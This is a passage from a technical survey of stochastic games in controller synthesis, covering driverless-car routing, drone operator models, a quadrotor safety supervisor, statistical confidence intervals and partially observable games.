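| investors, 9 months | 5 | two investors invest or wait; the market bars them or not | one investor's guaranteed profit | 116,838 | 90 |
| intrusion detection, 200 rounds | 4 | the defender picks a detection library; the attacker picks an attack | lowest total damage the defender can guarantee | 4,781 | 72 |
| radio jamming, 25 time slots | 3 | the user and the jammer each pick a channel | probability of sending in more than half the slots | 46,801 | 211 |
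| service network, 9 services | 7 | the customer deals with several providers at once | most unpaid services the customer can guarantee | 2,993,308 | 4,531 |

In the three-month investor game described earlier, simultaneous moves raised the profit guaranteed against a hostile rival by 15%. The investor achieves this by investing immediately with probability 0.495 and otherwise usually in the second month. If the rival cooperates with the investor, simultaneous moves make no difference, because the rival only has to avoid interfering. They do affect the two investors' combined profit. The market has enough information to determine when barring an investor would be worthwhile, but not which of the two is about to invest.

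For intrusion detection, the researchers computed optimal policies but gave no damage figures. Suppose, for example, that one attack causes 6 units of damage, another causes 3, and each library detects only one of them. If the attacker sees the defender's choice, as in a turn-based model, the defender should guard against the larger attack and accept 3 units of damage per round. If they choose simultaneously, the defender can guard against the larger attack with probability 2/3, and the expected damage is 2 units whichever attack comes. A turn-based model of simultaneous choices would therefore overstate the damage by half.

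The paper gives no success probabilities for radio jamming either, but a simplified version is easy to solve. With two channels that are always free, a jammer who sees the user's choice can block every message. If they choose simultaneously, the user gets through half the time. The paper describes the aim as sending at least half the messages, but its formula requires more than half. This difference can matter in a short run. Over ten slots with simultaneous choices, the user sends at least five messages with probability 0.62 and more than five with probability 0.38.

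### From seven households to a real neighbourhood

A flaw found in a small model is usually worth taking seriously, because the solver returns a strategy that breaks the protocol and an engineer can judge whether a real participant could carry it out. A real participant clearly could carry out the reputation attack, since its arithmetic does not depend on the size of the model.

Finding no flaw in a small model is much weaker evidence than finding one. The repaired microgrid rule held up in models with at most seven households, where each household accounts for at least a seventh of all contacts with the manager. In a neighbourhood of thousands, one household hardly affects the price, so it has less reason to hold back and may be harder for the manager to spot. The sensor study covers at most five sensors, whereas the earlier simulations used 1,000.

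The modellers also chose the numbers, which are easy to get wrong. A comment in the microgrid code describes demand as nine tasks per household per day. But the manager contacts only one household per step, so with three households the code produces at most nine tasks a day for the whole neighbourhood, or three each. Demand determines how often tasks overlap, and so how much a household can gain by ignoring the rule. An engineer should therefore repeat the analysis at several levels of demand before relying on the size of any effect.

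None of these studies reports a comparison with a running system, and no later comparison turned up. It is therefore unknown whether real households would notice the incentive or act on such a small gain. A cheaper test than building a microgrid would be to give the strategy from the seven-household game to a few of the 100,000 simulated households and check whether they still benefit.

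## Case studies of robots, vehicles and human operators

When a household breaks an energy protocol, the modeller can represent its motive as a reward. Pedestrians and drone operators usually do not want a controller to fail, so the modeller needs another basis for deciding what they may do. In some studies, researchers assumed this behaviour, and in others they fitted it to people in experiments. In a study with a real quadrotor, the researchers limited a ground vehicle's behaviour by its maximum acceleration.

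### Driving through an English village

Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, computed route and hazard decisions for a driverless car. They based the task on the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 competition for such cars, and took the roads from OpenStreetMap. Each road segment is a small game. When the car enters it, chance draws a set of at most two hazards. If there are two, the environment picks the one that appears, and the car then picks a reaction, which may cause an accident:

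| Hazard | Reactions and their accident probabilities |
|---|---|
| pedestrian | brake 0.01, change lane 0.03, honk 0.04 |
| traffic jam | honk 0.01, U-turn 0.02 |
| obstacle | change lane 0.02, U-turn 0.02 |

These numbers stand in for road statistics, which the prototype did not have.

The environment has little power in this model. Chance offers a given pair of hazards with probability tanh(λ₁ · λ₂ · length)/6, where λ is 0.05 for pedestrians, 0.1 for jams and 0.02 for obstacles. On a 100-metre segment the three pairs together have a probability of about 0.13, and otherwise the environment has nothing to decide. Even when it does choose, a car that always takes the safest reaction faces a risk of 0.01 from a pedestrian or a jam and 0.02 from an obstacle. The worst choice therefore adds at most about 0.0005 to the accident risk of the segment, which is roughly 0.008 in total. Replacing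 the adversary with a random draw would hardly change the safety figure. (An obstacle can do more harm to the route, because on a single-lane road it forces the car to turn round.)

The car had to reach its target with probability at least 0.7, avoid accidents with probability at least 0.7, and collect an expected road quality of at least 6. Chen and colleagues found strategies for Charlton-on-Otmoor, with 43 road segments and 501 states, and for Islip, with 125 segments and 1,527 states. In Islip the car sometimes takes roads that lead away from its target. Road quality is a score multiplied by the length driven, so a detour on a good road adds to the total.

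The bound on accidents adds almost nothing here, because an accident ends the trip and a car that reaches the last segment has therefore had none until then. The real trade-off is between arriving and driving on good roads. An accident risk of 0.3 would be unacceptable in a real car, so the target vector is best read as a test of the algorithm. The researchers' pictures show the strategies against an environment that picks hazards uniformly at random, which is an average case rather than the worst case covered by their theorem.

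The strategies also update their memory at random, as multi-objective strategies often must. Parker points out that synthesised strategies are hard to explain because they usually lack the high-level structure of a human design. This would matter to a passenger who wanted to know why the car had turned away from the target.

### An aircraft that shares decisions with its operator

A Global Hawk drone ran off the runway after its operator told it to taxi at 6 knots and its mission-planning software accelerated it to 155. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche et al., 2015) cites this accident as a reason to include the operator in the model. In the paper's example, an unmanned aircraft photographs up to six waypoints on a road network that runs partly through restricted zones where flying is dangerous. The aircraft mostly flies itself,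 but the operator steers the camera, orders another circuit if the picture is bad, and chooses the next road at three of the waypoints, called checkpoints.

In the model, the operator's performance is random. Workload is low or high with equal probability, and the chance of a good picture is, for example, 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high. After T pictures the operator is tired, and both chances drop by a factor f. The model's form follows studies of people who watch for rare signals. In one study, response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of their initial level. Feng and colleagues state that the model's numbers are fictional, because they had no data from real operators.

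The first model was an MDP with about 60,000 states, in which the operator's choice of road also follows known probabilities. For a mission to three waypoints, the fastest plan took about 400 time units and entered restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones altogether took at least 1,040 time units.

The choice of roads affected this trade-off most, followed by the operator's accuracy and then fatigue. In a rough calculation with an average accuracy of 0.85, a rested operator needs 1.18 circuits per waypoint and a tired one (f = 0.7) needs 1.68. A circuit takes 10 time units, so fatigue adds only about 5 per waypoint, while every stretch of road takes 60.

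An MDP also lets the planner fit the route to a particular operator. For an operator who always avoids restricted zones, the lowest-fuel plan used 8 units. For one who tends to fly into them, perhaps for lack of training, it used 5 units and went through a zone. A safety engineer might not want this second plan, which relied on the operator's tendency to enter restricted zones because the objective was only to minimize fuel.

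### Which of the operator's choices are adversarial

In the game version, workload and picture quality stay random, but the operator freely chooses the road at a checkpoint and the angle of approach at every waypoint. Feng and colleagues leave these choices open not because they assume the operator is hostile, but because the operator may redirect the aircraft when something unforeseen happens, and nobody can give reliable probabilities for that.

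A completely free operator makes the guarantee worthless for the six-waypoint mission, because the worst operator sends the aircraft round the same three waypoints for ever. The researchers therefore added a delegation probability d, with which the operator leaves the choice of road to the aircraft. If every road that the operator picks leads back to the same checkpoint, the expected number of detours before the aircraft may choose is

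(1 − d)/d,

which is 1 for d = 0.5, 9 for d = 0.1, and infinite for d = 0.

The results on the three-waypoint mission fit this pattern. The guaranteed expected time was about 3,500 time units without delegation, while the published curves for delegation probabilities between 0.4 and 1 range from 300 to 500. A modest assumption about the operator therefore makes the guarantee much less pessimistic, without requiring statistics about particular roads.

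Feng and colleagues suggest measuring d in training, since it does not depend on the map. But the model assumes that the chance of delegating is the same at every checkpoint, and an operator who delegates half of all choices may delegate the simple ones and keep the hard ones. The average from training would then overstate how often the aircraft makes the hard choices. Feng and colleagues mention linking delegation to workload and fatigue as an extension.

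### Between a free operator and a known one

Feng and colleagues also describe a way to add data gradually. At a checkpoint with three roads, an operator's habit is a triple of probabilities, one for each road, and all possible triples form a triangle. The free operator may use any point in the triangle, while an MDP assumes a single point. Feng and colleagues call the permitted part of the triangle the admissible operating region. It is an uncertainty set of the kind used in robust MDPs, and each of its corners can be the habit of one observed person.

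Suppose that only one of the three roads leads straight to the next waypoint, and that training logs show three operators taking it with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. In the game, the adversary can behave like any of them, or switch between them from one visit to the next. In the worst case, it takes the right road with probability 0.3 each time. If each wrong turn leads back to the same junction, the vehicle makes about 2.3 wrong turns on average before the right one. The plan is valid for all three operators and any mixture of them, but not for a fourth who takes the right road with probability 0.1.

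The analysis also shows where more data would help. If the corner at 0.3 limits the mission's performance, the engineer should study that operator's behaviour before the others'. Feng and colleagues describe this loop but do not run it on real logs.

### Behaviour learned from people in a virtual environment

*Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a model of human behaviour that psychologists and computer scientists had already studied. The model is a Q-table from reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, and it estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each situation. The researchers automatically converted the table into an MDP of the person in a given scenario, then used a model checker to find the best policy for a robot that interacts with that person.

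Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, applied the idea to robots that move among people. Their behaviour models can draw on experiments in which people performed dynamic tasks in a virtual environment. They again translated the models into MDPs, and also used PRISM-games to analyse stochastic games.

Predicting how often a person takes the less attractive action requires a choice rule as well as a table of rewards. One common rule gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/τ), where Q(a) is the Q-value of action a and τ measures how erratic the person is. Suppose that walking on has a Q-value of 2 and stepping aside has a Q-value of 1. The person then steps aside with probability 0.27 if τ = 1, but only 0.12 if τ = 0.5. A robot that relies on people stepping aside would therefore meet more than twice as many cooperative people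 at τ = 1 as at τ = 0.5.

A game can bound this uncertainty while still using the data. If the experiments only narrow τ to between 0.5 and 1, the adversary may choose any probability from 0.73 to 0.88 that the pedestrian walks on. The robot's guarantee then holds for every pedestrian whose probability is in that range. If the adversary could choose any probability, the robot would have to plan for a pedestrian who never steps aside.

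A model fitted to human behaviour is better evidence than the invented operator, but it may still be inaccurate. People may keep less distance in a virtual environment, where a collision does not hurt, than they would from a real heavy machine. A model that reproduces typical walking paths may also be wrong about sudden steps, which are the most important movements for safety but the rarest in the data.

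### Turning continuous motion into a finite game

The models so far have finitely many states, but the position and speed of a real aircraft vary continuously. A finite abstraction divides their range into cells and treats each cell as one state, so it doesn't record where in the cell the system is. For systems without randomness, the usual remedy is to let an adversary choose the exact point within the cell and any disturbance, such as a gust of wind.

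In *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games*, an extended version of a 2021 conference paper, Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues show that random disturbances need not be treated as adversarial. Suppose a gust pushes a drone back half the time when it tries to cross into the next cell. An adversary controlling the wind could keep the drone out forever, but if the gusts are random, the drone eventually crosses with probability 1. In their game, a random player controls the wind, while the adversary still picks the drone's position within its cell.

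Solving this game shows where the controller can succeed with probability 1, and requires only a list of the cells that the system might reach, not exact probabilities. Another method then uses the exact probabilities to compute the chance of reaching that region, which gives a lower bound on the true success probability. The program was up to about 150 times faster than an earlier tool on examples from other researchers, although part of the speedup may come from the programming language, since the earlier tool is written in Python and the new one in C++.

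### A supervisor for a quadrotor

*Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) uses a finite abstraction to supervise an unverified controller for a quadrotor that follows a ground vehicle. For one minute, or 600 decisions made 0.1 seconds apart, the quadrotor must stay within 0.5 metres of the vehicle on both the north–south and east–west axes. The north–south rule also limits how fast the quadrotor may drift outwards once it has been within 0.3 metres. The quadrotor can accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² on each axis. The vehicle is the adversary and can accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s², which is chosen with knowledge of the quadrotor's latest choice.

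The researchers treated the axes separately. For each, they divided relative positions from −0.5 to 0.5 metres and relative speeds from −0.4 to 0.4 m/s into 2,000 cells of 0.02 metres by 0.02 m/s. They also divided the quadrotor's accelerations into 25 intervals and the vehicle's into 12.

Two error terms connect this finite game to the continuous system. While the quadrotor flies, the program also tracks an abstract copy of it that moves from cell to cell. The number ε is the largest permitted distance between the real position and the copy's, and δ is the probability, at each step, that the distance exceeds ε. The program computes the risk of breaking the safety rule within n + 1 steps as

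risk(n + 1) = min over û of ( max over ŵ of ( (1 − δ) · average risk(n) + δ ) ),

where û is the abstract quadrotor's acceleration and ŵ the abstract vehicle's. The average runs over the possible next cells. In each of them, the program assumes the worst real position within ε of the copy.

Here ε was 0.0674 metres, so the copy has to stay within about 0.43 metres to guarantee that the real quadrotor stays within 0.5. This margin is about an eighth of the 0.5-metre limit.

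δ was 0, which is important over 600 steps. Even δ = 0.0001 would add up to a risk of almost 6%, when the researchers allowed 1% in total. It may seem odd that δ can be 0 when the noise has no upper limit. The reason is that the program applies the same noise to the real system and to its copy, so the noise cancels out of the difference between them. What remains is the rounding to cells and to a limited set of accelerations. A correction term in the quadrotor's acceleration, proportional to the current difference, keeps that remainder small.

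### How the supervisor decides

At each step the unverified controller proposes an acceleration, and the supervisor makes two checks:

1. It looks for an abstract acceleration that would keep the copy within ε of the real quadrotor. If there is none, it rejects the proposal.
2. It computes 1 − C₁ · C₂ and rejects the proposal if this exceeds the permitted risk η. C₁ is a lower bound on the probability of having stayed safe so far, given the accelerations already used. C₂ is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe from now on, if the quadrotor follows the proposal once and a backup controller flies it afterwards.

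After a rejection, the backup controller, which Zhong and colleagues call the safety advisor, supplies the acceleration for that step.

The factor C₁ keeps small risks from adding up past the limit η, which can happen with shields that apply a separate threshold to each action. Suppose η = 0.01, past choices carried a risk of 0.006 and the new proposal carries 0.005. Each risk is below the limit, but together they give 1 − 0.994 · 0.995 ≈ 0.011, so the supervisor rejects the proposal. Zhong and colleagues prove that the total risk stays at or below η whatever the vehicle does. With a limit of 0.01 for each axis, the risk of breaking either rule is at most 0.02.

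### Results in simulation and on hardware

Zhong and colleagues tested the supervisor in 100,000 simulated runs and on a physical quadrotor, whose position a motion-capture system measured:

| | Simulation | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified controller | random accelerations | AI-based, trained by reinforcement learning |
| Ground vehicle | random accelerations | followed a clover-shaped path |
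| Proposals accepted, east–west | 70.5% | 2.5% |
| Proposals accepted, north–south | 70.0% | 8.0% |
| With the supervisor | safe in 100% of runs | stayed within the limits |
| Without it | safe in 0% of runs | left the north–south limits |
| Average computing time per step | 2.4 ms | 3.4 to 4.2 ms |

The simulation is a weak test of the guarantee against an adversary because the vehicle moved at random. The researchers found its worst-case strategy hard to compute. The 100% failure rate without the supervisor is unsurprising, since the quadrotor accelerated at random.

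In the physical test, the quadrotor stayed within its limits, and the computation took a small fraction of the 100 milliseconds available. However, the backup controller supplied at least 92% of the accelerations. Zhong and colleagues explain that the AI-based controller did worse on the real machine than in simulation because its training model did not match the hardware. The supervisor kept this mismatch from causing a safety violation, as intended, but an engineer who wanted the AI-based controller's performance would have got very little of it.

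The mismatch is also a reason for caution about the guarantee, which holds for a linear model with normally distributed noise. The researchers estimated the noise level from trials on the test-bed, so the model has some empirical support. But one or two flights cannot confirm a risk of 1%. Even 100 flights without a violation would not rule out a risk of 2%, which would produce that result about 13% of the time.

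### When it helped to treat a person as an adversary

Feng and colleagues give the clearest evidence of overcaution, because they modelled the same mission both ways. The free operator raised the expected time from around 400 time units to 3,500, and a planner could do little with the larger figure. The driving study avoided this problem by leaving the environment almost no choice, but its guarantee depends mainly on invented probabilities. The quadrotor could meet a risk limit of 1% against a free adversary. Zhong and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a supervisor that models the vehicle as random, so it is unclear how many of the rejections were due to the adversary.

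The difference seems to be what limits the other party. The quadrotor can accelerate about four times as hard as the vehicle and reacts ten times a second, so even a worst-case driver cannot get away from it quickly. The model works without a theory of how people drive, so its guarantee covers a careless driver, a malicious one and a computer. An engineer can check the assumed limit by measuring the vehicle's acceleration. The same approach should suit a robot that has to avoid a pedestrian during the next half second, because someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers only 0.75 metres in that time.

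Over a whole mission, physical limits no longer help, because an operator has time to choose every wrong road. The modeller needs an assumption about the operator's habits, such as a delegation probability or a region fitted to training logs. A reasonable design for a robot among people would combine a planner that relies on observed habits with a lower-level supervisor that assumes only what a human body can do. If the habits change, the robot arrives late, but the supervisor's guarantee against collisions still holds.

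## Games with estimated probabilities or imperfect sensing

The quadrotor's guarantee relied on noise estimates from trials and on a motion-capture system. Outside a laboratory, an engineer may have fewer trials and worse sensors, so the guarantee needs a margin for errors in the noise estimates and the sensor measurements.

### From observations to an interval

Suppose an event has an unknown probability p, and an engineer observes it with frequency f in n independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that f is far from p:

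Pr(|f − p| ≥ c) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nc²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a permitted error probability δ and solving for c gives

c = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, c = √(3.689/2,000) ≈ 0.043. If the robot delivers 850 of 1,000 parts by the long route, the 95% confidence interval for its success probability is 0.807 to 0.893. With 17 successes in 20 trials, c is 0.30 and the interval is 0.55 to 1. Halving c takes four times as many trials, so reducing c to 0.01 requires about 18,400 trials.

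The formula does not use f, so it gives loose bounds for rare events. If no collision occurs in 1,000 runs, the one-sided version of the inequality limits the risk to at most 0.039, while solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a much tighter limit of 0.003. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) develops methods that estimate transition probabilities more precisely from the same simulation data.

### From intervals to a range for the value

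A game usually has many unknown probabilities, and the interval estimated for any of them could be wrong. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities, so to keep the overall error probability within δ, the engineer allows each of the m intervals an error probability of δ/m. The intervals widen slowly as m grows. With 1,000 observations for each probability and an overall confidence of 95%, the margin is ±0.043 for one unknown, ±0.064 for 100 and ±0.080 for 10,000. Collecting the data is a bigger problem, because every action in every state needs its own 1,000 observations.

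The workshop has three unknown success probabilities, for the long route, the clear aisle and the blocked aisle. With 1,000 trials of each, the margin is ±0.049. Suppose the observed frequencies are 0.85, 0.99 and 0.6. Solving the game with the lower ends of the intervals gives a value of 0.551 in the aisle and 0.801 at the start, and the upper ends give 0.649 and 0.899. With 95% confidence, the value at the start therefore lies between 0.801 and 0.899, and a robot that takes the long route achieves at least 0.801. If an action has several possible successors, the solver uses the worst and best distributions within the intervals, as in a robust MDP.

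The 0.801 refers to future deliveries, while the 95% refers to the trial data. If the trials happened to be unrepresentative, the robot may fall short of 0.801 for as long as it works there.

### Model checking from simulated plays

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gave the first algorithm that computes such a range for reachability in stochastic games. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning the true value lies in the reported interval with at least the chosen confidence. In the "black box" setting, the algorithm has access to the starting state, whose turn it is, which actions are available, and a lower bound p_min on the positive transition probabilities. It can also simulate any action. In the "grey box" setting, it also has access to the number of possible successors of each action.

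The program simulates a batch of plays, counts the outcomes and computes a lower estimate for each transition probability. These estimates add up to less than 1. Bounded value iteration assumes that the remaining probability leads to failure when it computes the lower bound and, in a black box, to success when it computes the upper bound. For example, if an action leads to the goal once and to failure four times, the observed frequency of failure is 0.8. With an error probability of 0.1, the one-sided formula gives a margin c of 0.48, so the probability of failure is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 and the action's value is at most 0.68. An earlier method would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update in this example.

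End components cause a further difficulty, since a set of states may look closed only because the simulation missed an exit. If the program lowers the upper bound for such a set too early, the bound could fall below the true value. An exit has probability at least p_min, so n samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To keep this probability to 0.001 when p_min = 0.01, the program needs 688 samples of each action that seems to stay inside the set.

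The program solves the game again after every batch, and each attempt is another chance to be wrong. Ashok and colleagues therefore allow an error of δ/2 for the first attempt, δ/4 for the next and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. They used batches of 10,000 plays and stopped after 30 minutes. These are the widths of the resulting intervals for games:

| Game | States | Grey box | Black box |
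|---|---|---|---|
| sensor network | 1,240 | 0 | 0.859 |
| cloud deployment | 8,842 | 0.0003 | 0.049 |
| team formation | 12,476 | 0 | 1 |
| energy users, one property | 62,245 | 0.096 | 1 |
| energy users, another property | 62,245 | 0.0006 | 1 |

An interval of width 1 gives no information about the value. In those three cases the program did not finish the first batch. Knowing the number of successors helps so much because the program can then stop allowing for unseen outcomes. If all the successors of an action have value 1, the action also has value 1 whatever the probabilities, so an interval based on samples can have width 0.

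The plays came from existing computer models, so generating another 10,000 would take only computing time. A physical robot could take months to complete as many missions. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) provides similar guarantees for long-run averages, but only for models without an opponent.

### Concurrent games with interval probabilities

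If the players move simultaneously, the solver has to handle both uncertain probabilities and randomized strategies. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) adds a third player, nature, which chooses the transition probabilities from their intervals. As in a robust MDP, nature moves in an extra state and needs only the corners of each uncertainty set. Here it moves after both players have chosen their actions. Because nature works against the controller, it and the environment can be treated as one player, which gives an ordinary finite concurrent game.

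He and Parker prove that the value stays the same if nature commits before the players move, so the program doesn't have to build the extra states. In each round, it finds the worst distribution for every pair of actions under the current value estimates, puts the resulting average into the table, and solves the matrix game as before. It can find the worst distribution by giving every successor its minimum probability, then assigning the rest to the successors with the lowest value estimates, up to their maximums.

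Suppose the entries 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2 in the two-door room are each uncertain by ±0.05, while the 1.0 is certain. The worst-case table has 0.35 and 1.0 in one row and 0.85 and 0.15 in the other. Its value falls from 0.63 to 0.59, and the robot's probability of going left falls from 0.54 to 0.52.

The method requires each transition to be either impossible or to have a positive lower bound. Intervals estimated from data can violate this requirement. A transition that occurs 30 times in 1,000 trials is possible, but Hoeffding's margin of 0.043 extends its interval to 0. The engineer then needs a tighter interval or independent knowledge of the smallest possible probability.

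The experiments compared ordinary games with versions in which every probability other than 0 and 1 was uncertain by up to ±0.01:

| Game | States | Ordinary, seconds | Robust, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| radio jamming | 1,623 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| robot coordination | 20,450 | 16 | 32 |
| shared radio channel | 413,035 | 226 | 292 |
| shared radio channel | over 2 million | 4,670 | 4,261 |

Adding robustness roughly doubled the solving time at worst. The largest game was faster to solve because its estimates converged in fewer iterations. In the jamming game, an uncertainty of ±0.01 reduced the user's guaranteed success probability from 0.77 to 0.71.

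The published robust values for a coalition that minimises an expected cost need checking before anyone relies on them, because they are lower than the ordinary values (12.84 instead of 13.15 in the robot game). A true worst case for the robot could not be lower, because nature can choose the same probabilities as in the ordinary game. Nature seems to have helped the robot in these runs, probably because He and Parker define it as the opponent of whichever player maximises.

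Finding equilibria takes far more computation. A robust equilibrium must remain an equilibrium for every choice of probabilities, and there may be none even if each individual game has one. For two robots with separate goals and 20,450 states, the computation time rose from 9 seconds to 48 minutes.

### Estimates that feed several models

An estimated probability may also be the input to another model. ULTIMATE, a framework by Calinescu and colleagues, links models of different types and estimates their external parameters from logs, trials and expert knowledge. It supports frequentist methods, which use only the observations, and Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief and update it. With a uniform prior, seventeen successes in twenty trials give a posterior mean of 18/22 ≈ 0.82. An expert's prior can compensate for scarce data, but the estimate then depends partly on the expert's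 judgment.

The main example for ULTIMATE is a robot that helps a person with restricted mobility to put on a coat. One model uses trial data to compute the probability that the robot picks up the coat within 90 seconds. Another uses the measured accuracy of two image classifiers to compute how often the robot correctly recognises whether the person is all right. A third sets how often the robot uses each classifier. The pick-up probability and the rate of correct recognition then go into a model of the dressing, where the robot chooses between dressing the person slowly or quickly. ULTIMATE works out the order of these computations and calls the appropriate solver for each.

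The supported model types include stochastic games, although this example contains none. The example passes single numbers from one model to the next. To state a confidence level for the final result, an engineer would have to pass intervals instead and divide the permitted error among all the estimates.

### When the controller cannot see the state

The robot in this example observes only the classifier's output, not the person's true condition. In a partially observable game, each player receives an observation after every step, and its strategy may depend only on its own observations and actions. A player must therefore make the same choice after any two histories in which its observations and actions were the same.

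Take the two parallel aisles, with a worker in one of them and a sensor that reports the correct aisle with probability 0.8. A robot that takes the other aisle succeeds with probability

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.912,

compared with 0.795 without a sensor and 0.99 with a perfect one. If the worker stays put and the robot can take three readings with independent errors, the majority is correct with probability 0.896, and the robot's success probability rises to 0.949. It now has to remember its readings. It can summarise them in a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

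Even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs, which makes the theory much harder. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, point out that key questions are undecidable even with a single decision maker. For example, no algorithm can determine for every MDP with hidden states whether some strategy reaches the goal with probability above a given threshold. The question is at least as hard for games. Limiting the number of steps makes it decidable, because only finitely many histories are possible. Discounting allows approximation, because distant rewards hardly count.

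If both sides have partial information, the controller also has to consider what the environment believes about the controller's beliefs. One-sided games avoid this by letting the environment see everything, including the controller's observations, so it can compute the controller's belief. As before, the guarantee remains valid but may be pessimistic. Parker notes that researchers have studied partial observation much less in games than in single-agent models.

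### Neural networks that interpret the state

A camera-based controller often uses a neural network to turn continuous measurements into a category, or percept. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models two agents that choose actions simultaneously. The continuous environment then changes, and a network assigns each agent a new percept.

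The state space is infinite, but common kinds of network divide it into finitely many regions, each with a single percept. The method also requires that rewards are constant within each region, and that the points from which an action leads into a given region form finitely many regions. Value iteration can then solve one matrix game per region instead of one per point, splitting regions where necessary. Discounting ensures that the estimates converge.

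The example has two cars in a 4 × 4 area with two parking spots, and a network with ten hidden neurons that assigns positions to 16 grid cells. One car tries to park while the other tries to crash into it. The discount factor is 0.6, so a reward eight steps away counts for 1.7% of its full amount, and the result is not the probability of parking safely. The strategies may use the exact coordinates as well as the grid cells, so the network affects the rewards and the available actions but does not limit the information the agents can use. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) extends these models to agents with separate aims and a limited number of steps.

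The 2023 paper removes the access to exact coordinates for one side. In its driving example, a car sees only whether a network considers a pedestrian unlikely, likely or very likely to cross, while the pedestrian sees everything. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value for every belief of the car, and repeats three steps:

1. It solves linear programs to find both sides' best choices at the current belief.
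2. It uses the results to tighten both bounds there. The value is a convex function of the belief, so this can also improve the bounds at other beliefs.
3. It moves to the next belief that contributes most to the remaining gap, and returns to the start when no such gap matters.

Yan and colleagues prove that the gap at the initial belief eventually falls below any chosen ε. The proof covers discounted rewards in games that have a value, and a game with a continuous state space may not have one. Their program represents a belief as a finite set of weighted points, and a good approximation may need many points.

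The examples are small. Besides the pedestrian crossing, there is a pursuit game in which the pursuer uses a network to identify which of nine grid cells it is in. With a less precise network, the pursuer repeatedly mistook its own position, and the evader exploited the errors. Average accuracy can hide this weakness. A sensor may be right in 80% of test situations, but if a worker always stands where it fails, the result for a robot that relies on it falls from 0.912 to 0.6. Repeating the reading doesn't help if the network makes the same mistake every time.

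The analysis covers only the network in the model. In the driving example, the network's input is the position of a box around the pedestrian in two successive images. The guarantee does not apply if the separate software that draws the box misplaces it or misses the pedestrian.

### What statistical confidence leaves out

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent trials with one fixed probability, and the resulting interval applies to the robot's later missions only if they have that probability too. If the floor wears down and the long route's success probability drops to 0.75, the old interval of 0.807 to 0.893 no longer contains it. Recent data can reveal the change, but it would typically take about 200 new trips for a 95% interval to exclude the old figure of 0.85.

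An omitted variable can make the interval misleading even if the underlying probabilities stay fixed. Suppose the robot delivers light parts with probability 0.95 and heavy ones with probability 0.75, and the trials contained equal numbers of both. More trials would narrow the interval around 0.85, but on a day with only heavy parts the true probability is 0.75. If someone else decides what the robot carries, the engineer should include the weight in the model and let the adversary choose it.

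The data may also come from an adversary who was holding back. Ashok and colleagues assume that the analyst can choose the adversary's actions during sampling, or that the adversary plays fairly, because otherwise it could hide its best strategy until later. If the model lists "block" as an action and nobody tries it, the black-box program gives it a range from 0 to 1, so the result for the short route is safe but guarantees nothing. If a worker instead blocks the aisle half-heartedly during the trials, so that the robot gets past 80% of the time instead of 60%, the program gives a narrow interval around 0.8, which is wrong. To avoid this, the engineer can have test staff play the worker and block the aisle as effectively as they can.
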